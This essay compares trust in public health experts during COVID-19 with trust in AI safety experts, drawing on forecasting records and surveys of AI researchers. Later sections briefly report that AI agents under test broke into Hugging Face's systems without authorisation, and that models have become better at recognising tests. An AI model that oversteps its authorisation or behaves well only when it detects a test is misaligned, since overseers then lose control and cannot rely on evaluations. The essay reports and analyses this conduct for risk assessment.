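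After adjustment for age, income and similar factors, people with a lot of trust in doctors had nearly five times the odds of being vaccinated against COVID-19 as people with none. Trust may have led people to accept vaccines, people who had refused a vaccine may have then lost trust in the doctors recommending it, or something else may have influenced both.

### The reversal in American public health since 2025

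In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, removed all 17 members of the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines. TechTarget reports that their replacements are typically more sceptical of vaccines. In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of diseases covered by routine childhood vaccination from 17 to 11. Kennedy predicted that the change would "rebuild trust in public health".

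KFF found that among adults who had heard about the new schedule, 53% trusted federal health agencies less because of it and 14% trusted them more. In the de Beaumont poll, trust rose slightly among Republicans, from 63% to 67%, but fell among Democrats from 92% to 34%. In the same poll, 68% of adults were concerned that leaders' personal beliefs had too much influence on federal recommendations, according to HealthDay's *Trust In CDC Plummets Under Trump Administration, New Poll Shows* (2026).

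Other organizations and states began to do the CDC's job of guiding vaccination, as major medical societies kept endorsing the traditional vaccine guidance. By March 2026, according to KFF, 30 states had announced that they no longer used the CDC's recommendations as their benchmark for some or all childhood vaccines. That month a federal judge blocked Kennedy from carrying out key changes, including the new recommendations for children (Axios, 2026). In the autumn Trump issued an executive order calling for the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to be split into three separate shots (KFF, 2026). On 17 November the United States lost the measles elimination status it had held since 2000, according to WWNR's *More Americans call childhood vaccines extremely important, Gallup finds* (2026).

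Polls suggest most people trusted their doctors rather than the officials. In KFF's July 2026 figures, individual health care providers were the most trusted source of health information among supporters of both parties. Axios reports that Americans overwhelmingly trust paediatricians over the administration for medical advice.

In August 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center gave 1,904 adults two statements about vaccines and autism. According to International Business Times' *Most Americans Reject Vaccine-Autism Link, New Poll Finds* (2026), 55% chose the American Academy of Pediatrics' position that studies have repeatedly found no credible link, and 18% chose the CDC's revised wording, which treats the question as open. The survey measures agreement with a statement more than trust in an organisation, because many people had made up their minds about vaccines years before.

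For AI safety experts, the American reversal suggests that official powers do not guarantee trust. The CDC kept its powers but lost the confidence of many people, while doctors who could only advise kept it. Most people have met a doctor but few have met an AI safety expert, so AI safety experts cannot expect the same loyalty. The reversal also shows that whoever wins an election can replace the experts inside an official body without changing its name or powers.

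### The trust and powers that AI experts start with

Americans already trust AI scientists less than other scientists. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed thousands of Americans between 2023 and 2025 for a study in *PNAS Nexus*, which ScienceBlog describes in *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts*. On a five-point scale, AI scientists scored 2.97 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.62 for climate scientists and about 3.6 for scientists in general. AI scientists scored lowest on unintended consequences, at 2.33 in 2025, compared with 2.99 for climate scientists.

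These scores describe AI scientists in general, most of whom do not work on safety. Someone who worries that AI research will have dangerous unintended consequences partly agrees with AI safety experts, so the low score could make those experts' factual warnings easier to believe. It could also reduce trust in them, because the public may not distinguish researchers who build AI systems from those who warn about them.

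AI scientists had one advantage over public health experts, which was that opinion of them was less divided by politics. In a study led by Dror Walter, political ideology explained only 2% to 7% of the variation in people's views of AI scientists, compared with 31% for climate science. Walter said AI had not become politicised in the United States, "at least not yet". That could change, as it did for the CDC, which had the trust of both parties in March 2020.

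Governments have begun to create official powers over AI but have given few of them to AI safety experts. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that employs such experts, tests models and advises ministers but is not a regulator. The EU has had powers to enforce parts of its AI Act since August 2026, and European officials decide how to use them. An Illinois audit law could give outside specialists a formal role in checking developers. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary.

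The institute's position is closest to SAGE's. If ministers block a popular AI product and say they are following the science, the public may blame the institute's researchers for the ministers' decision. The researchers could reduce that risk by publishing their advice and stating which questions they left to ministers.

### Cowen's argument about the wrong experts

In his 2023 column *AI Experts Aren’t Always Right About AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen argues that America let public health experts dominate pandemic decisions that involved much more than health. He says their training taught them to put safety first, and he quotes Anthony Fauci's later remark that he was not an economist. Cowen fears that the public is about to make the same mistake by trusting computer scientists on what to do about AI.

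Cowen's main example is Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google and warned about the technology. Cowen doesn't question Hinton's intentions or technical knowledge, but he has not seen AI critics produce a systematic cost-benefit analysis. Such an analysis would have to count the diseases AI might cure and the other disasters it might prevent. Cowen also thinks that predicting how AI will affect jobs, or how multiple AI systems might keep one another in check, takes social science as well as computer science.

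A simple formula shows which parts of the decision belong to whom. Ignoring its side benefits, a restriction on AI is worth imposing if

p × r × L > C,

where p is the probability of a disaster without the restriction, r is the share of that risk the restriction removes, L is the size of the loss and C is the cost of the restriction, including benefits that arrive late or never. If p is 2% and the restriction removes half the risk, it is worth imposing only if it costs less than 1% of the loss. AI safety experts know most about p, though they disagree widely about it. They know something about r, but it also depends on whether foreign developers would observe the restriction, which is a question for political scientists. Economists can help to estimate C. How to value L is partly an ethical question, on which none of these experts has special authority.

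Cowen is therefore right that technical knowledge cannot settle policy. In Bennett's terms, this is a reason to withhold recommendation trust, but less of a reason to withhold epistemic trust, because an expert who knows nothing about labour markets may still be right that nobody can reliably control a new system.

His account of the pandemic is less convincing. He lists four American failures: botched testing, long school closures, slow vaccination and unnecessary economic damage. Only the closures and the economic damage clearly involve trade-offs between health and other goods. Better testing and faster vaccination would have served both health and the economy, so including an economist in the decisions would not obviously have fixed either problem. British ministers also repeatedly chose looser or later restrictions than their advisers wanted, which counts against the idea that the experts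 were in charge.

Cowen himself goes beyond trade-offs. He writes that even very impressive AI systems will probably lack the skills to destroy or enslave people. That is partly a claim about society, where he thinks intelligence matters less than AI researchers suppose, but it is also a forecast of AI capabilities. An economist has no better claim to expertise on those than a computer scientist has on unemployment. Cowen partly accepts this. He says the debate rests largely on people's prior beliefs, lists his own, and concedes that the question of who the experts on such beliefs are may have no answer.

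His argument is weakest against people who can only advise. A health official who closes a business ought to weigh the owner's income against the infections avoided, because nobody else will do so before the business closes. A researcher who reports that a model deceived its testers imposes no burden on anyone, and a legislator can still ask economists what a restriction would cost. If researchers had to finish a full cost-benefit analysis before speaking, legislators would hear about the danger late or never. It is fairer to demand this analysis when a researcher campaigns for a particular law, such as a halt to training larger models, and fairer still if that law passes and the researcher helps enforce it.

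### Whether AI safety experts should avoid overreach

Since COVID-19, experts have often been told not to overreach. For those with official authority, this means using no more power than the evidence and the law support, and not presenting value judgements as scientific results. The UK and American reviews both support that advice. Clearer boundaries between guidance and law would have helped the British police, and a list of options with their drawbacks would have left American officials to defend their own choices.

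For someone without authority, the same advice can mean saying less, and the British record shows how harmful that could be. The Inquiry summarised the response of all four governments as "too little, too late", and in autumn 2020 ministers delayed action that advisers were asking for. Those delays would have been easier if scientists had kept quiet for fear of seeming political. An AI safety expert who says nothing about a dangerous model leaves the decision about its release to people who know less about it, including some who profit from releasing it.

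The lesson therefore applies only partly to AI. AI safety experts can separate what they know from what they want done, and admit that a restriction has costs, without losing any influence. But telling them to stay out of policy altogether would get the lesson backwards, because they have almost no power beyond giving advice.

The full lesson will apply to any AI safety experts who gain official powers. The Inquiry recommends that emergency powers come with time limits and regular reports to Parliament. These safeguards would fit AI imperfectly because a lockdown can end when infections fall, but nobody has said what measurement would show that a ban on superintelligent AI, such as the one in Alex Sobel's bill, was no longer needed.

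## Checking claims against what happened

Governments could lift lockdowns when infections fell because they had infection counts. Epidemiologists also learned from these counts where they had been wrong, often within weeks. AI safety experts get similar feedback on some of their claims, but not on the claim that AI could kill everyone.

### Why expertise needs feedback

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) asked when a professional's intuition deserves trust. They expected to disagree. Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options, while Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman had interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had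 almost no value, but he remained just as sure.

Kahneman and Klein agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must offer regular cues to what will happen, and the expert must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could spot a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, using signs that had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A stock trader has no such signs to learn, because the price already reflects any useful public information. Kahneman and Klein put long-term political forecasts in the same category as stock picking, citing Philip Tetlock's finding that highly educated specialists predicted distant political events no better than ordinary newspaper readers.

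People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. One early 20th-century physician accurately predicted which patients would develop typhoid. He confirmed his hunches by feeling their tongues, and he was infecting them because he did not wash his hands between patients. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments with such misleading feedback "wicked".

A person can be an expert at one task and a novice at another. Auditors may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at detecting fraud. Kahneman thinks that success at short-term tasks gives professionals confidence that they carry over to long-term ones, where feedback is late, sparse and ambiguous. AI safety experts face the same risk, because the constant practice that may make a researcher very good at breaking a model's safeguards does not teach her how AI will affect civilisation by 2100.

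Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, however, and people can also reach correct conclusions by calculation, as astronomers do when they predict eclipses. The argument that AI could cause human extinction may therefore be right even though experts lack feedback, but their confidence adds little to it. Confidence that nothing will go wrong also adds little, since it too depends on a long-term forecast about companies, governments and a new technology.

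### What public health could measure

In early 2020 doctors disagreed about giving steroids to COVID-19 patients, because steroids calm inflammation but also weaken the immune response. The British RECOVERY trial let doctors on both sides see which patients they had been right about. It randomly assigned hospital patients to usual care with or without the steroid dexamethasone. By June, about three months after the trial began, it had shown that dexamethasone cut deaths by about a third among patients on ventilators and by about a fifth among those receiving oxygen. Patients who needed neither did not benefit.

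Pfizer's vaccine trial produced an equally clear result later that year. Researchers gave about half the participants the vaccine and the other half a placebo, then counted who fell ill with COVID-19. They found 8 cases in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group. Because the groups were almost equal in size,

efficacy = 1 − 8/162 = 95%.

If the vaccine had done nothing, this result would have been like getting only eight heads in 170 coin tosses. But the trial measured illness over only a few months, and it did not test whether vaccinated people could infect others. Officials went beyond the data if they promised that protection would last or that vaccinated people could not spread the virus.

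Epidemiologists' forecasts were also scored regularly. In April 2020 the CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, to which research teams sent weekly predictions of deaths. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 models over 79 weeks, using more than half a million predictions. Each prediction came with ranges, including one that should have contained the true number 95% of the time. The scoring penalised wide ranges, and penalised narrow ranges heavily if they missed by far.

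The benchmark was a crude model whose central forecast kept weekly deaths at their latest level. Nine of the other 27 models failed to beat it. Three models were so overconfident that their 95% ranges contained the true number only about a third of the time. An ensemble that combined all the eligible models was the most accurate overall. It had 39% less error than the benchmark, and its 95% ranges contained the true number 90% of the time.

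Even the ensemble did poorly when the epidemic was changing direction. It tended to predict too few deaths while they were rising and too many while they were falling. Forecasts were also less accurate the further ahead they went. Across the teams that covered all 50 states, error was about 76% higher at four weeks than at one week. For the two teams that tried to forecast 20 weeks ahead, it was roughly three to four times as high as at one week. Epidemiologists' record is therefore good evidence for trusting their combined forecast for next week but much weaker evidence for trusting one for next year, and forecasts of human extinction from AI usually cover decades.

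### How sure experts were in April 2020

Individual experts did worse than the ensemble when they answered without preparation. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) surveyed 140 British experts and 2,086 laypeople in April 2020, asking for four predictions about the end of the year. For each prediction, participants also gave a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true answer.

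| Forecast for 31 December 2020 | Experts' median | Laypeople's median | Outcome | Experts whose range contained it | Laypeople whose range contained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 30,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections | 4 million | 250,000 | About 6.4 million | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 10 | 50 | 4.55 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 9.5 | 40 | 11.8 | 57% | 20% |

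If the experts had judged their own uncertainty correctly, about 75% of their ranges would have contained the outcome on each question. The highest share on any question was 57%. Laypeople did far worse, even those who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test. Someone who trusted his own judgement over the experts' because they were overconfident would probably have ended up further from the truth.

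The median expert predicted about 40% of the deaths that the UK officially recorded, which gives little support to the claim that experts exaggerated the pandemic. But the experts overestimated how deadly an infection was worldwide, so they did not consistently overstate or understate the danger.

The survey does not measure the accuracy of the government's advisers. Recchia and colleagues recruited their experts through social media, and the sample included 65 statisticians but only 19 epidemiologists. All the outcomes except the number of deaths are estimates.

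### How to score a probability

Recchia and colleagues tested calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events occur. If a forecaster gives each of 100 events a 70% chance and about 70 happen, she is well calibrated. But a well-calibrated forecaster is not necessarily useful. Where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts do not help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

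The Brier score rewards forecasts that are both calibrated and informative. For a yes-or-no event it is

(p − o)²,

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Metaculus, a forecasting platform that analysed its own AI forecasts, disputed the claim that a score of 0.207 was no better than a coin flip. A well-calibrated forecaster who said 70% every time would average 0.21, so Metaculus is right that the score beats guessing, though not by a wide margin.

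Scores like these become informative only after many events. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in the next decade and another gives 10%, and the decade passes quietly. The first forecaster had given that outcome a probability of 99% and the second had given it 90%, so the evidence favours the first by a ratio of

0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1.

A listener who began with no preference between the two forecasters should now put the chance that the first is right at about 52%. If the risk stayed the same in every decade, the evidence would favour the first forecaster by 20 to 1 only after more than 300 years without a catastrophe. If the two had disagreed by the same amount about something that could happen every week, 100 weeks without it would favour the first by nearly 14,000 to 1.

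A catastrophe would be more informative, because it would favour the second forecaster by 10 to 1, but by then it would be too late to prevent it. It is also hard to check someone's small probabilities by collecting many of them. Even if 100 unrelated events each have a 1% chance of happening, there is a 37% chance that none of them will.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The most ambitious attempt to get around this problem was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, or superforecasters, people who had made unusually accurate short-term predictions in earlier tournaments. Participants explained their forecasts and tried to persuade one another, and FRI offered money for persuasive reasoning.

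*Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 6% and 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

Four months of argument barely narrowed the gap. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views when results are unlikely to embarrass them. Participants who were most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future, but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

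FRI could not wait until 2100 to score the long-term forecasts, so it also asked participants to predict one another's answers. Those who did this best tended to give lower probabilities of catastrophe. This is weak evidence about the risk, because someone can accurately predict opinions that turn out to be wrong.

There are several reasons not to rely heavily on either median. Commenters on FRI's announcement noted that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement regard extinction from AI as an urgent problem. About half the experts dropped out, so those who finished may have been unusually interested in human extinction. The superforecasters had earned their reputations on questions that resolved within about two years. Thirteen members of Samotsvety, another group of skilled forecasters, gave a 25%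 chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. Their question was different, since a takeover need not kill everyone, but their answer suggests that skilled forecasters do not all share the superforecasters' low estimate.

The wording of a question can matter even more. In a separate FRI survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the question asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. An FRI employee, writing in the comments in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, because the experts had already thought through their views and the superforecasters were used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could exceed the eightfold gap between the two groups' medians.

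The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked forecasts on the 38 short-term questions, out of 172, whose answers are now known. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. Across four tests of AI ability, superforecasters had given the progress that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given it 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

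The Olympiad result favours the experts by 3.7 to 1, much more than a quiet decade could favour either forecaster in the earlier example. But it is evidence about how fast AI improves, and someone can expect rapid progress without expecting a disaster. The experts' optimism about technology also made them less accurate than the superforecasters on the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. The experts expected it to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it actually cost $7.50.

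The two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions, and individuals in both failed to beat a simple forecast that existing trends would continue. FRI found no correlation between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk. A layperson therefore cannot yet use Goldman's track-record test to choose between 3% and 0.38%. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030.

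The Forecasting Research Institute also brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. They worked together to find questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds.

This approach makes sense because a prediction can test a disagreement only if the two sides expect different results. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked another panel how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a median estimate of 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters. Such an event would be easy to recognise, but it would not show which group was right about extinction, because both groups think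 it is likely.

The pace of AI progress may be more revealing. The same panel's median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of people within five years. An expert who holds these views should become more or less worried depending on how fast AI progresses over the next few years.

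### Whether governments should use these probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of AI extinction risk are too unreliable to inform policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from records of earlier crashes, but there are no such records for extinction caused by AI. Astronomers can use physics to work out whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, but no comparable theory exists for AI. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement, and nobody can show whose judgement is good on events this rare. They also think that governments owe people good reasons for restricting them, and that a forecaster's hunch is not a good reason, even if it is expressed as a percentage.

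The tournament supports much of Narayanan and Kapoor's case, since four months of discussion and a later check of accuracy did not show which estimate of extinction risk to believe. But a government that refuses to put a number on the risk still has to judge it, because if it lets a company train a far more powerful model, it is acting as though the risk is acceptable. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that some policies, such as stronger defences against cyberattacks and pandemics, make sense whatever the risk is.

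Rough estimates can also be enough for some decisions. By the cost-benefit formula p × r × L > C, a measure that would remove half the risk is worth adopting if it costs less than 0.19% of the loss on the superforecasters' estimate, or less than 1.5% on the experts' estimate. The disagreement matters only if the measure's cost falls between those figures. However, the true probability could lie outside the range of these estimates. People can also value the survival of humanity so highly that even a tiny probability seems to justify any cost.

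The argument also applies to low estimates. Nobody has shown that 0.38% is a more reliable estimate than 3%, so Narayanan and Kapoor give a reason to distrust both but no reason to think the risk is small. Their case is strongest against a costly ban based mainly on an estimate of extinction risk. It is much weaker against requiring companies to report serious incidents, because those reports would be useful even if extinction risk were close to zero.

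### What AI safety experts can measure in 2026

Most of AI safety experts' data comes from laboratory tests. Researchers can count how often a model deceives a user, helps with a dangerous request or completes a cyberattack on a simulated network, then run the same test on the next model. On these narrow questions, they get the quick, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein described.

But some of that feedback may be misleading. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models have become better at telling tests from real use. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, its testers will learn to trust it for the wrong reason, much as the typhoid doctor learned to trust his hunches. Tests can also exaggerate the danger, for example when the scenario leaves the model few harmless ways to achieve its goal.

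Some questions about AI can be tested in randomized trials, as dexamethasone was. Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned novices to do laboratory tasks related to producing a virus, with or without help from AI models. They found no clear difference between the groups in how many people completed the full set of tasks. This is somewhat reassuring about novices, but the trial used models from mid-2025 and did not test what trained biologists could do with AI.

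More evidence, this time from outside the laboratory, came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had authorised the intrusion. METR, which tests AI models, published an investigation of the agents' behaviour in August. The intrusion caused no known harm to ordinary people.

AI safety experts had warned for years that capable systems might do things nobody had authorised, and that developers might fail to contain them. Both happened in the intrusion. To cause extinction, AI systems would also have to defeat a determined human effort to stop them, and kill everyone or take permanent control. The intrusion did not test whether they could do that. It also does not show that the agents wanted power, because a system can break rules just to do well on its task.

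Suppose, for illustration, that events like the intrusion are twice as likely in a world heading for extinction by AI as in one that is not. Someone who had put the chance of extinction at 3% should then raise it to about 6%, and someone who had put it at 0.38% should raise it to about 0.76%. Their estimates would still differ by a factor of nearly eight.

Incident counts are also hard to interpret without knowing how much AI agents are used. A rise in reported intrusions could mean that agents are behaving worse, that people are using more of them, or that companies are reporting a larger share of incidents. To tell these apart, researchers would need to know how many agents were running, for how long and with what access, and companies hold most of that information. Epidemiologists had a similar problem in early 2020, when more testing turned up more cases, but they could check the trend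 against hospital admissions and deaths, which were harder to miss.

### Whether to wait for more evidence

Casper and colleagues (2025) warn that calls for "evidence-based" AI policy can become an excuse for doing nothing. Tobacco companies kept demanding more proof that smoking was harmful long after the evidence was strong. AI companies control much of the access outsiders need to study their systems, so a government that waits for evidence before regulating may never get it. Casper and colleagues want rules that produce information, such as requirements to document models and report incidents.

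Bommasani and colleagues (2025) put more emphasis on basing policy on credible evidence, but they do not want governments to wait passively for it. They favour testing before release, monitoring of harm after release, and legal protection for outside researchers. These measures are close to what Casper and colleagues recommend, and people who disagree about the risk of extinction could support most of them.

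It is harder to agree on burdensome restrictions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Waiting is reasonable if the evidence is likely to arrive in time to be used. Doctors who waited for the RECOVERY result could treat their next patients differently. British ministers hesitated in March 2020 and acted a week too late, even though they had far more data than AI safety experts have on extinction.

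If a government bans a kind of AI research early and no disaster follows, it may never learn whether the ban prevented one. A restriction that expires unless researchers find a specified danger would limit the harm from a mistake, but only if it allows the tests that could reveal that danger.

### When "follow the data" works for AI

During the pandemic, people often told officials to follow the data. That advice also applies to claims about AI that researchers can check soon. AI safety experts can predict what the next models will be able to do, with dates and probabilities, and then publish how accurate they were. They can also publicize reassuring results, such as the one from Hong and colleagues, as much as alarming ones. Laypeople could then judge the experts' track record on those claims, though that record would not cover predictions about extinction.

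The advice does not work for extinction itself. A sceptic who refuses to take the possibility seriously until there is data on it is waiting for evidence that nobody would survive to see. AI safety experts can make the opposite mistake by treating the intrusions of 2026 as early cases of the catastrophe they fear. A break-in at a software company is a different kind of harm from extinction, and the two can be linked only by argument. Experts who make that argument can help listeners by showing which steps researchers have tested and which rest on judgement.

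Governments can still use data to decide when to act if they choose measurements that change before the harm occurs. They could, for example, require stronger containment for any model that can break into a well-defended network without human help. Health officials similarly used hospital admissions to decide when to impose restrictions, before the wards were full. But they knew from earlier patients roughly how many infections led to an admission, and how soon. Nobody knows how many intrusions by AI agents would come before a catastrophe, or whether any would, so governments would have to guess where to set the limit even with an exact measurement.

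## How many experts agree, and who counts as one

When people can't check a forecast against what happened, they often ask how many experts share it. Critics describe extinction warnings as the view of a loud minority, while campaigners reply that AI researchers themselves put the chance at 10%. Surveys partly support both claims because their questions and respondents differ.

### What the surveys asked

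AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, has been surveying AI researchers since 2016. It ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in one of six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% replied. After excluding people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 responses.

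The main question was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. Other researchers saw a version limited to the next 100 years, or one about people's inability to control advanced AI. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods acknowledges that nobody can tell how much of this probability refers to literal extinction. Someone who expects people to survive without any say in their future could give the same number as someone who expects everyone to die.

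People who work on such risks gave higher figures. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and related fields asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The question covered every cause, including nuclear war. Among the 59 who allowed their answers to be published, the median was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

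In a Delphi study, 272 other experts rated risks anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revised their ratings. The study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), counted policy advisers and governance specialists as experts alongside AI researchers. The panel judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Because the study counted $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, this result is not necessarily more alarming than the AI Impacts result.

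| Survey | Who answered | Outcome in the question | Median or main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers, 15% of those invited; 1,321 saw this version | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI, with no deadline | 5% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 AI researchers, about 10% of those invited | The same | 10% |
| Delphi study, late 2025 | 272 experts on AI and its governance | More than a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, by 2030 | Above 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
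| Summit survey, February 2026 | 59 attendees | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | A standing panel of AI experts | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

Only the first two rows measure the same thing. Even between those two, the rise from 5% to 10% may partly reflect a change in who replied, since the response rate fell by a third.

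### Three claims that need separate counts

Most AI researchers agree that the risks deserve more work. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 72% of respondents wanted more or much more research on AI safety. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found similar support in a smaller survey. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 answered. Of these, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

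These majorities may have risks other than extinction in mind. Researchers in the AI Impacts survey worried most about false information, which 83% called a substantial or extreme concern. Fewer than half said the same about powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Even the safety leaders at the February summit leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while 43 of the 59 wanted more spent on preventing people from using AI to seize power.

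AI researchers split almost evenly on whether the risk is at least 10%. The median estimate is 10%, so no more than half put the risk above that, and the claim that most do is false. About a quarter put it at 25% or more, as did the median summit attendee.

Very few researchers name extinction as their main worry. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports a mid-2024 survey that asked 4,260 AI researchers what one thing about AI worried them most. Only 3% of the answers concerned existential risk, and another 4% concerned alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common answer, at about 11%. A researcher can, without contradiction, give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening. But the result counts against citing the 10% median as evidence that the field is preoccupied with extinction.

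The third claim is that AI development should slow down or stop. In December 2024 AI Impacts asked researchers which global pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic. No option had a majority, with 34% choosing faster, 29% the current pace and 34% slower. Support for "much slower" had grown from 5% to 9%.

Opinion may have changed since. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in the first nine days of October 2026, after a summer of intrusions by AI agents. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 39.2% wanted development of the most advanced AI to slow down, 15.7% wanted a temporary pause and 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace. The first two groups total 55%, but the margin of error would be about 10 points either way even if the sample had been random, so this is weak evidence that a majority wants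 a slowdown or a pause. It is better evidence that only a minority still wants a pause, because support would have to more than triple to reach half.

The public is more favourable to a pause. A poll for Politico in September 2026 asked people in six Western countries whether to pause or continue developing more powerful AI. According to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, between 45% and 51% in each country chose the pause, and between 31% and 40% chose to continue. A campaigner for a pause can therefore claim considerable public support, but not that most AI researchers agree.

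### Selection, framing and skill

Survey results can depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people who had come to hear about AI risk at Harvard, using nearly the same question as AI Impacts. Their median answer fell between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the researchers surveyed in 2023. The Harvard survey came more than two years later and changed the wording slightly, which may explain some of the gap, but people who attend a talk on extinction are also unusually likely to be worried about it.

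AI Impacts tries to avoid this problem by writing to every author it can find, describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and paying respondents, typically $50. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) still suspected that researchers who see little danger had not opened the survey. AI Impacts has a good reply. In 2023, respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so respondents who were already very worried cannot have produced that figure. Only about 10% of respondents had a particular interest in the subject.

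This check misses researchers who ignored the survey because they don't take the subject seriously. It also comes from 2023, when more people replied. The 2024 survey had a 10% response rate. If 51% of those who answered put the risk at 10% or more, but only 30% of those who didn't answer would have done so, the true share would be about 32%. Nobody has shown that the gap is this large, but the survey can't rule it out. The organisers also think their sample contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the venues AI Impacts uses to find participants.

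Other critics object to the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey and declined to take part. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many questions were written from the perspective of people who expect disaster, and that answering some meant assuming machines would one day outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher, took part but later regretted it because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answered that at least one survey should measure whether researchers worry about extinction, even if others cover different risks.

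Her reply justifies asking the question, but it does not show that the answers are stable. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. For automating every occupation, the date was 2098. Answers to the extinction questions have been steadier. In 2023, the median was 5% or 10% for all four versions.

O'Donovan and colleagues used an open question because they think asking for probabilities makes researchers look more certain than they are. But asking for "one thing" introduces its own bias, because people can't report their second-biggest worry. Their response rate was also lower. They report 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. About 5% of the people they invited finished it, and they analysed the answers of about 4%.

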